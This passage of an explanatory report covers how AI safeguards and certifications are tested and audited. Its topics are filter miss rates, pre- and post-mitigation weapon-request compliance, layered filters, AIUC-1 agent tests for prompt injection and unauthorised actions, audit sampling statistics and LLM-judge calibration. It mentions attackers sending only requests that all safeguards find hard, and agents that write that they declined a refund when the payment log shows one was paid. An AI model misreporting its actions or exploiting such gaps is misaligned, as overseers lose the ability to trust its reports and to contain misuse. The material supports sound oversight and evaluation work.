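The average also depends on the mix of test answers. With 250 answers in each category and the same miss rates, the filter would block about 81%. If South dropped the pathogen category, the figure would rise to 98%. A developer can raise its average block rate by choosing easy cases, much as it can raise a compliance rate by deciding that some controls don't apply. Reporting results by category prevents most of this if the categories are narrow enough. A single "weapons" category combining the last two rows of the test would have shown a miss rate of 13%.

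### Results before and after mitigation

In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, call for publishing the results of two kinds of test. The first measures a model's dangerous capabilities before any safety measures are added. The second checks whether the finished system refuses dangerous requests, including when someone tries to get around its safeguards.

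They argue that either result alone has more than one explanation. Suppose a finished system gives usable pathogen instructions in response to 1% of requests. If the model does so for only 2% of requests with every safeguard off, it probably doesn't know much about pathogens, and the safeguards have hardly been tested. The developer could put a more capable model behind the same safeguards next year and find that they let through far more. If the model gives usable instructions for 90% of requests with the safeguards off, the safeguards are stopping nearly all of them. But anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the filter, so the controls on access to the weights become much more important.

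Bowen and colleagues tried their approach on four models that newer ones have since replaced. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated the models' capability using WMDP-Chem, a set of questions about potentially dangerous chemistry that are mild enough not to set off safety filters. They then rewrote the questions as realistic requests from someone trying to build a chemical weapon, and recorded how often each model complied.

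| Model | Correct answers on chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 45% | Below 15% |

Comparing the models requires both columns. o1 and GPT-4o had similar chemistry knowledge, but GPT-4o complied far more often. Although o1's compliance was similar to Gemini 1.5 Pro's, a failure of o1's safeguards would have been worse because it had much more chemistry knowledge. The researchers concluded that o1 appeared safe to offer through a controlled interface as long as its weights stayed secure, and that GPT-4o needed stronger safeguards.

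The comparison between the two OpenAI models is fairly convincing because the gap in compliance is large. The sorting of models into safer and riskier groups is much less convincing, because it depends on cut-offs of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, which the researchers call arbitrary. A knowledge cut-off of 50% would have moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet into the high-capability group. A chemistry quiz is also an imperfect substitute for testing the model without its safeguards, since someone may know the facts and still be unable to put together a working plan. The researchers present the exercise as a proof of concept.

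They also compared what developers had published about their models. OpenAI had reported results from before and after mitigation for o1. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without clearly defining the term, and had not published results from after mitigation. Google's document for Gemini 1.5 included only results from after mitigation, and DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluation for R1. A customer could not have used these documents to compare the four companies' safeguards, even though three of the companies had done relevant tests.

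Developers have reasons to withhold their "before" results. Attackers could use them to choose which models to target, and storing a version without safeguards creates another danger. Bowen and colleagues suggest that a developer could, at a minimum, disclose only whether the model crosses a capability threshold that the developer set in advance. They also want government AI security institutes to have access to models without safeguards, under strict security. That seems a reasonable compromise for the most dangerous subjects, though customers would have to trust the institutes' conclusions without seeing the numbers.

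### Searching for the worst case

Adversarial testers choose each attempt based on what they learned from the last one. This helps them find weaknesses, but their success rate is not an estimate of how often the safeguard fails in ordinary use.

Suppose testers make 5,000 attempts to get past North's filter and five succeed, all in the last hour and all by the same method. North could report a failure rate of 0.1%, but that figure depends mainly on how soon the testers stopped after finding the method. No attempt had succeeded before then, and nearly every attempt may succeed for someone who knows the method. The formula auditors use to bound a failure rate when a sample contains no failures doesn't apply here, because it assumes a random sample.

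A random sample of real conversations has the opposite weakness. It can show how often ordinary customers receive a harmful answer, but it will almost certainly contain no attempt by a skilled attacker, because such attackers are so rare. Which test matters more depends on the harm. If a shop's chatbot is occasionally rude, the shop mostly wants to know how often. The search is more important for pathogen instructions, where a single success could be very serious.

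A search that finds nothing is hard to interpret, because the result depends on who was searching. Suppose North's filter has one serious gap. A novice has a 0.1% chance of finding it in any hour of work, and a specialist has a 5% chance. After 40 hours, the novice would still have found nothing 96% of the time, so a clean result from the novice says almost nothing about the filter. The specialist would have found nothing only 13% of the time, so the specialist's clean result is real evidence, although one such gap in eight would still escape. (The sum treats every hour as equally promising, whereas real testers learn and get tired.)

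Access matters in the same way. A tester who can see the filter's danger scores learns something from every failed attempt, while a tester with a customer account sees only a refusal. North might also suspend the accounts of people who keep sending dangerous requests. This is a useful separate safeguard, but if it locks the testers out early, readers will learn little about the filter from their report. Anyone who reports that testers found no way past a safeguard therefore needs to include the testers' expertise, hours and access, and whether the developer was free to shut them out.

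### Several safeguards in a row

Developers usually have more than one safeguard against the same harm. A request for pathogen instructions may have to get past a filter on the user's question, the model's training to refuse, and a filter on the answer. The three miss rates can be multiplied to find how many harmful requests get through only if the failures are independent, meaning that a miss by one safeguard doesn't change the chance of a miss by the next. In that case, safeguards that each miss 10% of harmful requests would together let through one in 1,000.

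Failures are often related because some requests are hard for every safeguard. The developer may have trained all three on the same examples, or built them from the same model, so that they all have the same gaps in biology. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 harmful requests are hard for all three. Each safeguard misses 80 of these and 20 of the other 900, which still gives it an overall miss rate of 10%. Suppose also that the safeguards fail independently within each group.

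| Safeguards in a row | Requests that get through if all failures are independent | Requests that get through if the safeguards find the same requests hard |
|---|---|---|
| One | 100 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 |
| Two | 10 | 64 |
| Three | 1 | 51 |

Each safeguard lets through 80% of the hard requests that reach it, so two safeguards let through 64 of the 100 hard requests and fewer than one of the others. With three, 51 requests get through, about fifty times as many as we would predict by multiplying the safeguards' overall failure rates. The third safeguard adds little because nearly all the requests that reach it are hard. An attacker who learns which requests are hard and sends only those succeeds 51% of the time against all three.

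The correct calculation for two safeguards is:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has missed)

In the example, the first safeguard misses 10% of requests and the second misses 64% of those the first missed, so together they miss 6.4% of all requests. If a developer publishes only that each safeguard misses 10%, the combined miss rate could be anywhere from 0% to 10%. It would be 0% if each safeguard caught everything the other missed, and 10% if both missed the same requests.

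North's earlier figures avoid this problem because the testers measured the filter on the 20 harmful answers that the main model had actually produced. They could therefore multiply 2% by 25% to get the correct rate, 0.5%. Suppose North had instead tested the filter on a separate collection of typical dangerous answers and found a miss rate of 5%. It would then have calculated that 0.1% of requests get a harmful answer, one-fifth of the true rate. The safest approach is to test the whole system as well as its parts. Developers can also choose safeguards that fail for different reasons. For example, a rule that only verified laboratories may use a model for advanced virology doesn't depend on a filter's ability to recognize dangerous biology.

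### AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents

Many companies now deploy AI agents, systems that pursue a goal by taking actions such as sending an email or issuing a refund. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is a start-up that certifies and insures agents. Its standard, AIUC-1, combines an audit of controls with direct tests of the agent. In July 2026, AIUC sent the standard's requirements and its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

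The release of July 15, 2026 has 51 requirements in force, in six areas. Six of them concern outside tests.

| Area | Requirements | Example | Outside tests with their own requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another | None |
| Security | 10 | Detect hostile input | Resistance to attack |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful outputs | Harmful outputs; outputs outside the agent's purpose; other high-risk outputs in the company's own list |
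| Reliability | 4 | Restrict unsafe actions | Invented facts; misuse of tools |
| Accountability | 15 | Name the person who approves each kind of change | None |
| Society | 2 | Prevent help with biological and other mass-casualty weapons | None |

Under each requirement, AIUC lists controls that a company should have and others that it may add. Some whole requirements are also optional, including those for flagging risky outputs for human review and for letting users pause or stop the agent. Two certified agents may therefore have quite different protections.

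In one of AIUC's examples, the risk is that an agent pays a refund it has no authority to pay. The company deploying the agent restricts it to approved tools, caps the size or number of transactions, and logs every tool call, meaning each time the agent uses another program. It may also require a person to approve sensitive actions. A tester then tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data and make decisions outside its purpose. The share of forbidden actions that go through is a miss rate, like a filter's.

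AIUC advises assessors to rely on records of what an agent did, such as its tool calls and the approvals it received, and to treat the agent's written reasoning as an unverified explanation. This is good advice for scoring tests, because an agent may write that it declined a refund when the payment log shows that it paid one. AIUC also points out that testing the underlying model alone cannot show that a particular deployment is under control, because the risk depends on which tools and permissions the company has given the agent.

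Accredited auditors, including Schellman and Sensiba, assess the company's controls. The British standards body BSI offers the "Operational Controls Audit" described in its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate after reviewing the results. It also writes the standard and insures the agents, which creates obvious conflicts of interest.

*What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes the AIUC-1 process from the point of view of Schellman, where Sigman is a manager. AIUC first looks for gaps in a company's policies and safeguards and helps close them. Next it tests the agent for problems such as invented facts, data leaks, unsafe tool calls and prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The full audit comes last, and the whole process usually takes four to eight weeks.

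The certificate lasts 12 months and stays valid only if the agent goes through technical tests at least every three months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, which sells customer-service agents and holds the certificate. Annual reviews are common in other frameworks, but quarterly tests better suit products that change every few weeks. The certificate reflects only the annual audit, however, as the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, so he advises buyers to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly test.

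### How AIUC-1 treats failures

None of the 51 requirements sets a pass mark, such as a maximum miss rate. The company defines its own risk categories and severity levels, which AIUC says should suit its circumstances and risk tolerance. For attacks on the agent, AIUC expects the company to assign each weakness an owner and a deadline according to its severity. Letting companies define their own levels makes sense for a standard that covers both coding assistants and interview bots, but one company may rate a failure "major" that another would rate "moderate".

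Neither the requirements nor the auditors' accounts give a number of failures that would rule out a certificate. The nearest thing to such a rule is the order of the work. Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services* describes a process in which potential vulnerabilities are found and repaired by the end of the testing stage. The auditor then evaluates all the evidence against the requirements and sends a report to AIUC. A company could therefore fail to get a certificate because the auditor found that it did not conform, or because AIUC was not satisfied when it reviewed the material.

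Fixing failures before certification is good for the agent's users, but it makes the final test results harder to interpret. Suppose an agent fails 45 of 900 tests, the company fixes those 45 cases, and the tester runs the same 900 again. The agent may now pass them all, but if the company patched only those particular cases, 900 new tests could produce nearly 45 failures. The requirements for outside tests include records of scope, results and repairs, but not new cases in the retest. A buyer should ask for the first-round results and find out whether the last round used new cases.

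Some requirements involve less testing than the scheme's name suggests. The requirements on misuse in cyberattacks and on help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons use the wording "implement or document guardrails". Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy requirements in the society area and in parts of the safety area, and recommends checking what testing supports them. A company could ask for tests of weapons-related answers by adding them to its own list of high-risk outputs, but that is largely its own decision.

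### KPMG's certificate and the AICPA pilot

In August 2026 the accounting firm KPMG became the first of the Big Four to hold an AIUC-1 certificate. It covers aIQ Capture, an agent that interviews KPMG's staff by voice and turns their expertise into material that others in the firm can use. KPMG (2026) reported that the agent underwent more than 900 technical tests in areas including invented facts, conversations on high-risk subjects, content safety and prompt injection. Aisha Tahirkheli, a KPMG principal, told CFO Dive that the tests found no critical or major vulnerabilities. She said the certificate is "evidence of rigor" and does not remove risk.

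This is better evidence than a "yes" on a questionnaire, since someone outside the firm tried to make the agent fail. But "more than 900" is itself a count, and KPMG's announcement omits most of what a reader needs to judge the result: results by category, the false-alarm rate, the testers' access and the definition of "major". If prompt injection made up a fifth of 900 tests, the agent faced 180 such attempts, which might be plenty or very few depending on who designed them. It is also unclear what counts as a test. Sensiba says AIUC-1 requires "thousands of adversarial prompts" before a certificate, which is compatible with KPMG's figure if one test can contain several prompts. Without a definition, buyers can't compare one agent's total with another's.

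More of this information should be in the full audit report, which includes the evaluation results. Fin advises buyers to ask for the report as well as the badge, and to check which product and which version of the standard it covers.

Accountants may soon provide such reports more widely. Bramwell (2026) reported on October 19, in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, that the AICPA, which sets the criteria for SOC 2, had partnered with AIUC. The partners describe their joint certification as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The Professions Cloud's guide for accounting firms, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026), describes it as a combination of the existing SOC 2 and AIUC-1 schemes. The certification is still being piloted, and Journal of Accountancy expects the full launch in early 2027.

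The combination is sensible because AIUC-1 tests behaviour that SOC 2 reports usually leave out and does not repeat the general security controls that SOC 2 covers. If a bank were buying an agent built on North's model, it could learn from a joint report who has access to its data and how the agent behaves when someone tries to misuse it. A buyer worried mainly about pathogen instructions would still have to ask whether anyone had tested for them.

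## Audit sampling

An assessor can rarely examine every occasion on which a control operated. Auditors use audit sampling, which means examining some items in a group to reach a conclusion about all of them. The arithmetic is simple, but the sample usually has to be larger than people expect.

### Controls, sites and occasions

An auditor of an AI developer might sample any of three things.

| What the auditor samples | Example of the whole group | What a random sample can help estimate |
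|---|---|---|
| Controls | The 90 controls that North marked compliant | How many of the 90 statuses are true |
| Sites | Nine data centres that run the same procedures | How many of the nine follow the procedures |
| Occasions on which one control operated | 1,000 exports of model weights | How often that control failed |

"We tested a sample of 60" could refer to any row of this table. If an auditor checks 60 of South's weight exports for two approvals, the result is evidence about dual authorization but not about South's other controls. If the auditor instead checks one record for each of 60 controls, the sample covers many controls, but a single good record is very weak evidence that a control worked all year. And a sample of 60 exports from one data centre can't show whether staff at another ignore the rule.

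Many audits sample at two levels, first choosing which controls to test and then which occasions to check for each one. Each level adds uncertainty, so a control that the auditor upheld after reading two records may still fail quite often. HUD, the US housing department, requires its auditors to document the sampling unit (the individual item they select) and to define clearly what they count as an exception. Readers of an AI audit need both facts to interpret its sample size.

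### Population, deviation, tolerable rate and confidence

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether South's dual authorization worked from January to June, when staff exported weights 1,000 times. Those 1,000 exports are the population, which is the whole group that the auditor's conclusion will cover.

A deviation is an export without two valid approvals. Sometimes South can't find the record of an export the auditor selects. In its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies, tells auditors to consider why a record is missing and ordinarily to count the item as a deviation. Otherwise a company could improve its results by losing records that show deviations.

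The tolerable deviation rate is the highest failure rate at which the auditor would still rely on the control. The PCAOB suggests that 5% or less may be reasonable if the auditor plans to rely heavily on the control and has no other test of it, and 10% or more if other evidence supports the control. These figures come from financial auditing, where a deviation often does no damage because an unapproved payment may still be proper. They seem much too generous for model weights, since a rate of 5% would mean 50 unapproved exports in six months, any one of which could be a theft.

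At 95% confidence, if the true deviation rate were as high as the tolerable rate, the auditor would wrongly pass the control at most 5% of the time. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the control works, which would also depend on what the auditor knew about South beforehand.

### Sample sizes when the auditor finds no deviations

Suppose a share *p* of South's exports are deviations. An export chosen at random is then free of deviation with probability 1 − *p*. If the population is large, the probability that *n* random exports are all clean is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. With *p* at 10%, ten exports would all be clean 35% of the time, so ten clean exports are poor evidence that the rate is below 10%. The auditor needs to keep adding exports until a clean sample would be sufficiently surprising:

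(1 − p)^n ≤ 1 − confidence

At 95% confidence and a tolerable rate of 10%, the condition is 0.9^n ≤ 0.05. With 28 exports the left side is 5.2%, and with 29 it is 4.7%, so the auditor needs 29. Taking logarithms gives the general solution, which the auditor rounds up to a whole number:

n ≥ ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − p)

| Tolerable deviation rate | Clean cases needed at 90% confidence | Clean cases needed at 95% confidence |
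|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 23,025 | 29,956 |

The same formula also gives the highest deviation rate consistent with a clean sample. If an auditor examines 25 random exports and finds no deviations, solving (1 − *p*)^25 = 0.05 gives a *p* of about 11.3%. At 95% confidence, up to about one export in nine could still be a deviation. As a rough rule, this upper limit is three divided by the number of cases examined.

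The size of the population hardly affects how many items an auditor must check, unless the population is small. To test for a 5% error rate, an auditor needs about 59 clean exports whether South made 5,000 exports or five million. In a small population, each check removes a noticeable share of the uncertainty, so fewer checks are enough. US federal fuel regulations apply this to gasoline manufacturers. eCFR's *Attestation Engagements* allows auditors to use a table based on 95% confidence, no expected errors and a tolerable error rate of 10%. They check 29 items from a population of 66 or more, but only 20 from a population of 26 to 40. They must select the items by simple random sampling.

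By that table, an assessor of 40 release reviews should read 20 of them. The assessor in the earlier example read three and found a signature on each. The assessor could then say with 95% confidence only that no more than 24 of the 40 lacked a signature, and only if the three were chosen at random.

### What one deviation changes

If the auditor finds one deviation, the calculation has to include the chance of finding exactly one as well as the chance of finding none:

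(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1) ≤ 1 − confidence

Auditors normally look up the answer. McGraw Hill's *EXHIBIT EB.1 Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance* reproduces the AICPA's figures for large populations, which include these upper limits on the true deviation rate at 95% confidence:

| Sample size | No deviations | One deviation | Two deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 17.7% | 23.2% |
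| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 10.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |

With one deviation in 60 exports, the best estimate of the deviation rate is 1.7%, but the true rate could be as high as 7.7%. The sample therefore no longer supports a tolerable rate of 5%. To allow for one deviation, the auditor would have needed to plan for a sample of 93 exports.

The PCAOB gives almost the same example. If the tolerable rate is 5%, an auditor who finds no deviations in 60 items may conclude that the risk of the true rate exceeding 5% is acceptably low, and one who finds two or more may conclude that it is too high. The example omits the case of exactly one deviation, but on the AICPA's figures one is already too many, because the upper limit on the deviation rate is then 6.4% even at 90% confidence.

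Samples this small often lead auditors to reject controls that should pass. If South's true deviation rate were 2%, well within the tolerable 5%, a random sample of 59 would still contain at least one deviation 70% of the time. The main remedy is a larger sample.

Auditors disagree about what to do after finding a deviation. *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) surveyed the sampling experts of six large accounting firms. Two of the experts said that the auditor can double the sample and accept the control if no more deviations turn up. Another said that auditors at their firm typically don't, because they would probably find more. Doubling the sample makes an auditor more likely to accept a bad control, but only slightly if it is done once. For a control with a true deviation rate of 5%, the chance of wrongly accepting it rises from 4.8%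 with a single sample of 59 to 5.6% if the auditor can test another 59 after finding one deviation. The chance would be much higher if the auditor kept adding cases until the result looked good.

The cause of a deviation also matters. If the one bad export happened because an approver clicked the wrong button, the auditor might reasonably treat it as a sign of a small, steady error rate. But if an engineer had forged the second approval, South would have to look for other forgeries, whatever the error rate. The PCAOB similarly expects auditors to consider the implications more broadly when they discover an irregularity than when they find an error.

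### Failures that happen once in 10,000 cases

Some AI failures matter even if they are very rare. North sends two million answers a day, so a harmful-answer rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 200 harmful answers daily. To show at 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that, North would need to review 29,956 random answers and find none harmful. At one minute per answer, this would take a person about 500 hours. If one answer were harmful, the required sample would rise to roughly 47,000.

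The 30,000 answers also have to be independent of one another. A model that gives one harmful answer in a conversation may well give another in its next reply, so 30,000 answers from 3,000 conversations contain less information than one answer from each of 30,000 conversations. The safest approach is to sample whole conversations and count each as one case.

The answers must also come from the kind of use the claim covers, so a random sample of ordinary requests can't replace a deliberate search by skilled testers.

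### What auditing rules require

The rules leave auditors a lot of discretion. PCAOB lets them use either statistical sampling, which lets them measure the risk of an unlucky sample, or nonstatistical sampling, which relies on their judgement. A nonstatistical sample should ordinarily be at least as large as an efficient statistical one. Either way, every item in the population should have a chance of selection, and ideally the sample should come from the whole period under audit. Under AICPA's *Audit Sampling* (2017), auditors expect a sample to be representative if it is free from selection bias. The results should then match, at the stated level of risk, what the auditor would have found by examining every item.

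In the survey by Christensen and colleagues, most firms that gave figures used 90% to 95% confidence and a tolerable deviation rate of 5% to 10%, and assumed they would find no deviations. Those inputs give samples of 22 to 59 cases. The survey is over ten years old and concerns financial audits, but it shows how far two careful firms can differ on the same control. A buyer who reads only "tested without exception" can't tell whether the auditor looked at 22 cases or 59.

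The UK Financial Reporting Council's *Thematic Review Audit Sampling* found too little evidence of the key judgements behind auditors' sample sizes. It also notes that auditors need judgement even to use their firms' sample-size calculators, and that firms vary in how much guidance they give. A calculator can give an exact sample size, but the result depends on a tolerable rate that somebody chose.

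Sampling is unsuitable for many controls. The PCAOB generally does not apply sampling to tests of controls that leave no documentary evidence, and the large audit firms seldom sample automated controls. Firms can reasonably skip sampling for conventional software, which applies the same rule each time. An AI output filter is also automated, but its success depends on the wording of each answer. It may block one dangerous protocol and miss another, so one successful test is weak evidence that it will work in the next case.

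When an organisation runs one management system at many sites, certification bodies can audit a sample of them. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF, 2023) set the minimum sample for a first audit at the square root of the number of sites, rounded up. Annual surveillance audits need 0.6 times the square root. Renewal audits need the full square root, or 0.8 times it if the system has proved effective. For a company with 1,700 local branches, the first audit must cover at least 42. At least a quarter of the sample, in this case 11 branches, must be random, and the auditors choose the rest to be as varied as possible.

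The square-root rule is not based on a confidence level. If 42 branches were all chosen at random and all were clean, about 115 of the 1,700 could still be failing at 95% confidence. If only the 11 randomly chosen branches are counted, that number rises to about 400. With nine sites, the auditors visit three. Even if they chose all three at random and found nothing wrong, four of the other six could be failing at the same confidence level.

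Small samples like these are defensible. The organisation must control all its sites centrally and include every one in its internal audits, so the certification body's visits are partly a check on that system. Under IAF's rules, a major nonconformity at any site also blocks the certificate for the whole organisation until it takes satisfactory corrective action, and the organisation can't avoid this by dropping the site from the audit. But a certificate that covers 1,700 branches isn't evidence that auditors visited any particular one.

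Auditors may use the square root only for sites that do very similar work. An AI developer's training cluster, its customer support office and its laboratory don't qualify, so a first audit would have to include all three. Individual certification schemes can set stricter rules. The IAF closed on January 1, 2026, when a new body took over its work, according to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026). The multi-site rule seems to still apply, since the US accreditation body ANAB lists it in its *ISO/IEC 17021-1 Management Systems Documents*.

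### Who chooses the sample, and how

The formulas above assume random selection. Auditors use other methods as well, some of them for good reasons.

| Method | How the items are chosen | Best use | Supports a failure rate for the population? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | Every item has the same chance | Estimating the overall rate | Yes |
| Stratified random | The auditor divides the population into groups and draws at random from each | Learning about small but important groups | Yes, if the calculation gives each group its proper share |
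| Risk-based | The auditor picks items that look suspicious or important | Finding failures | No |
| Haphazard | The auditor picks without a system and tries to avoid bias | Quick checks | Not with a calculated confidence |
| Auditee-chosen | The auditee supplies the examples | Learning how a control should work | No |

Suppose the auditor of South's exports picks 20 that staff made at night through the emergency account, and finds that six lack a second approval. This finding is important, and a random sample of 20 might well have missed it. But it doesn't mean 30% of all South's exports lack a second approval, because the auditor chose the exports most likely to lack one. Even if all 20 had been properly approved, the auditor couldn't use that result to estimate a rate for the other 980. Under PCAOB's *AS 1105*, results from items that an auditor selects in this way "cannot be projected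 to the entire population".

An auditor can combine the benefits of both methods by examining every emergency export and drawing a random sample from the rest. This gives an exact count of the emergency exports that broke the rule and an estimate of the rate of violations among ordinary ones. NIST's "focused" grade of coverage likewise adds specific items to a representative sample, though a reader would need to see the two sets of results separately.

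An auditor using haphazard selection may scroll through a list and stop wherever seems arbitrary. Auditing standards permit this, but people are not very good at being arbitrary, and may avoid the first and last entries or skip a thick file. Five of the six firms surveyed by Christensen and colleagues allowed haphazard selection in tests of controls, and only one of the five mentioned requiring a larger sample to compensate. A larger sample doesn't remove bias. South's exports are already in a numbered log, and any spreadsheet can pick random rows, so there is little excuse for selecting them haphazardly.

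Samples chosen by the auditee are the weakest evidence. If South chooses which export records to send and all of them are perfect, the formula for 59 clean cases doesn't apply, whether South sends 60 records or 600. Even if nobody cheated, South's staff may have sent the records that were easiest to find, which are probably the ones that somebody filed properly.

### Checking the whole log

AI developers keep many of their records in electronic logs, so an auditor may be able to check every record instead of a sample. A short program can check whether each of South's 1,000 exports has two valid approvals from different people. If the program finds eight deviations, the deviation rate among logged exports is 0.8%, with no sampling error.

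The SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024) describes PCAOB research which found that financial auditors sometimes analyse every transaction in an account. The PCAOB worried that they might still not get enough suitable evidence, and it tightened its requirements for audits of fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025. An auditor who examines every item still faces what the PCAOB calls nonsampling risk, such as choosing an unsuitable test or failing to recognise a deviation. If South's program accepts two accounts that belong to the same person, it will make that mistake 1,000 times, and it can't find an export that the log omits.

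Checking approvals is mechanical, but deciding whether an answer is harmful takes judgement. No team of people can read two million answers a day, so evaluators often use an automated judge, a language model that labels each answer. The judge's mistakes don't cancel out as the log gets longer.

Suppose the auditor runs a judge over one million of North's answers to find those that break North's content rules, a much wider class than pathogen instructions. Suppose also that 1,000 of the answers break the rules, and that the judge flags 90% of these and 1% of the acceptable answers.

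| | Flagged by the judge | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that break the rules | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Acceptable answers | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All answers | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

The judge's raw figure is 1.09%, nearly eleven times the true rate of 0.1%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a paper on this problem, deals with it by having people label a separate set of cases that the judge also labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses these cases to estimate the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of true positives that it recognises, and its specificity, the share of true negatives. In the example, sensitivity is 90% and specificity is 99%, so the false-alarm rate is 1%. The correction is:

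true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

With exact inputs, this gives (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.1%, which is correct. But the auditor has to estimate the inputs. Suppose people labelled 500 acceptable answers and the judge wrongly flagged five of them. The false-alarm rate would then probably be between 0.3% and 2.3%. At the lower end, about 8,500 of the million answers would break the rules. At the upper end, false alarms could account for every flag, so there might be hardly any violations. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from having only 500 labelled answers.

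People reading a random sample of the flagged answers would quickly recognize most of the false alarms in it. Misses are harder to count because they are scattered among nearly a million unflagged answers. If people read 3,000 of those at random and found no violations, the judge could still have missed almost 1,000.

A judge's error rates on one model may not hold for another. A judge that works well on North's old model may misgrade the new one, perhaps because the new model writes longer answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore recommends justifying any shared calibration and reporting the judge's error rates with confidence intervals. When two models are nearly tied, even a modest remaining bias can put the wrong one ahead. The paper also recommends stating which kinds of randomness the intervals cover. In North's case, an interval that reflects only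 the million logged answers would be extremely narrow and would exclude the true rate.

### Rechecking North's ninety passes

An auditor can also use sampling to find out how far to trust a compliance count. Suppose an auditor picks 30 of North's 90 self-declared passes at random, examines each thoroughly, and finds that the control is met in 24 cases and not met in six.

The share upheld is 24 out of 30, or 80%. Applied to all 90, this gives an estimate of 72 controls truly met. The interval around the estimate should reflect the fact that the auditor has already checked a third of the population, so only 60 controls remain uncertain. A common approximation for the standard error, with *N* controls in the population, *n* in the sample and a share *s* upheld, is:

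N × √[ s(1 − s)/(n − 1) × (1 − n/N) ]

The last factor corrects for the finite population. It falls to zero if the auditor checks all 90 controls, because nothing is left to estimate. For North, the standard error is 5.5 controls, and 1.96 times that is 10.7, so the approximate 95% interval runs from 61 to 83.

An exact calculation is better for numbers this small. It starts with every possible number of controls truly met and rules out those that would make a result as extreme as 24 out of 30 too unlikely. This gives an interval from 59 to 81. Ignoring the fact that there are only 90 controls in total would have given a wider interval, from about 55 to 83.

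North claimed that 90 controls pass, but the audit sample gives an estimate of 72, with a plausible range of 59 to 81. This assumes that the auditor judged all 30 sampled controls correctly and that the ten controls North reported as failing really do fail. The auditor had to check only a third of the 90 controls to get this estimate, which is much more informative than North's original count.

The estimate is a poor guide to the controls that matter most, though. Ten of North's 90 passes are for critical controls, and a random sample of 30 will include only three or four of them on average. If it includes three and the auditor upholds them all, the audit still can't rule out, at 95% confidence, that five of the other seven are unmet. The overall figure of 72 would be the same whether all six failures were minor or several were critical.

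The auditor can avoid this by sampling each group separately. With the same 30 checks, the auditor could examine all ten critical controls, ten of the 30 important ones and ten of the 50 minor ones. Here are two possible results, each with 24 controls upheld:

| Group | Passes declared | Checked | Result A: upheld | Result A: estimated met | Result B: upheld | Result B: estimated met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
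| Critical | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Important | 30 | 10 | 8 | 24 | 8 | 24 |
| Minor | 50 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 6 | 30 |
| All | 90 | 30 | 24 | 80 | 24 | 64 |

Each minor control in the sample stands for five, each important one for three, and each critical one only for itself, so it would be wrong to multiply 80% by 90 and get 72 in both cases. The figures for the critical controls have no sampling error because the auditor checked them all. The figures for the minor controls are less precise because the auditor checked only ten of the fifty. Most customers would accept that, and most would also prefer Result B, despite its lower total, because every critical control is in place.

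## Weighting controls by severity

A customer who prefers Result B to Result A, despite its lower total, is giving critical controls more weight than minor ones. Severity weights make that preference explicit. Each weight is a number that expresses how much the failure of a control matters. A company's weighted score is the share of the total weight that belongs to the controls it meets:

weighted score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + ... + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + ... + wₙ)

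In the formula, *w* is a control's weight, and *s* is 1 if the company meets the control and 0 if it doesn't. If all the weights are equal, the result is the ordinary compliance rate.

Suppose a customer gives critical controls a weight of 5, important ones 3 and minor ones 1.

| Group | Weight | Points available | North's points | South's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical (10 controls) | 5 | 50 | 50 | 20 |
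| Important (30) | 3 | 90 | 90 | 78 |
| Minor (60) | 1 | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| All | | 200 | 190 (95%) | 158 (79%) |

Weighting by severity turns the equal counts of 90 into scores of 95% and 79%. The scores differ only because the companies report different controls as failing. North still declares its own statuses, so its 95% is no more trustworthy than its original count of 90.

Even with these weights, the critical controls account for only a quarter of the points because there are so few of them. A developer could fail all ten and still score 75%. Anyone who sets weights should check the total weight of each group as well as the weight of each control.

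### How the US Defense Department scores contractors

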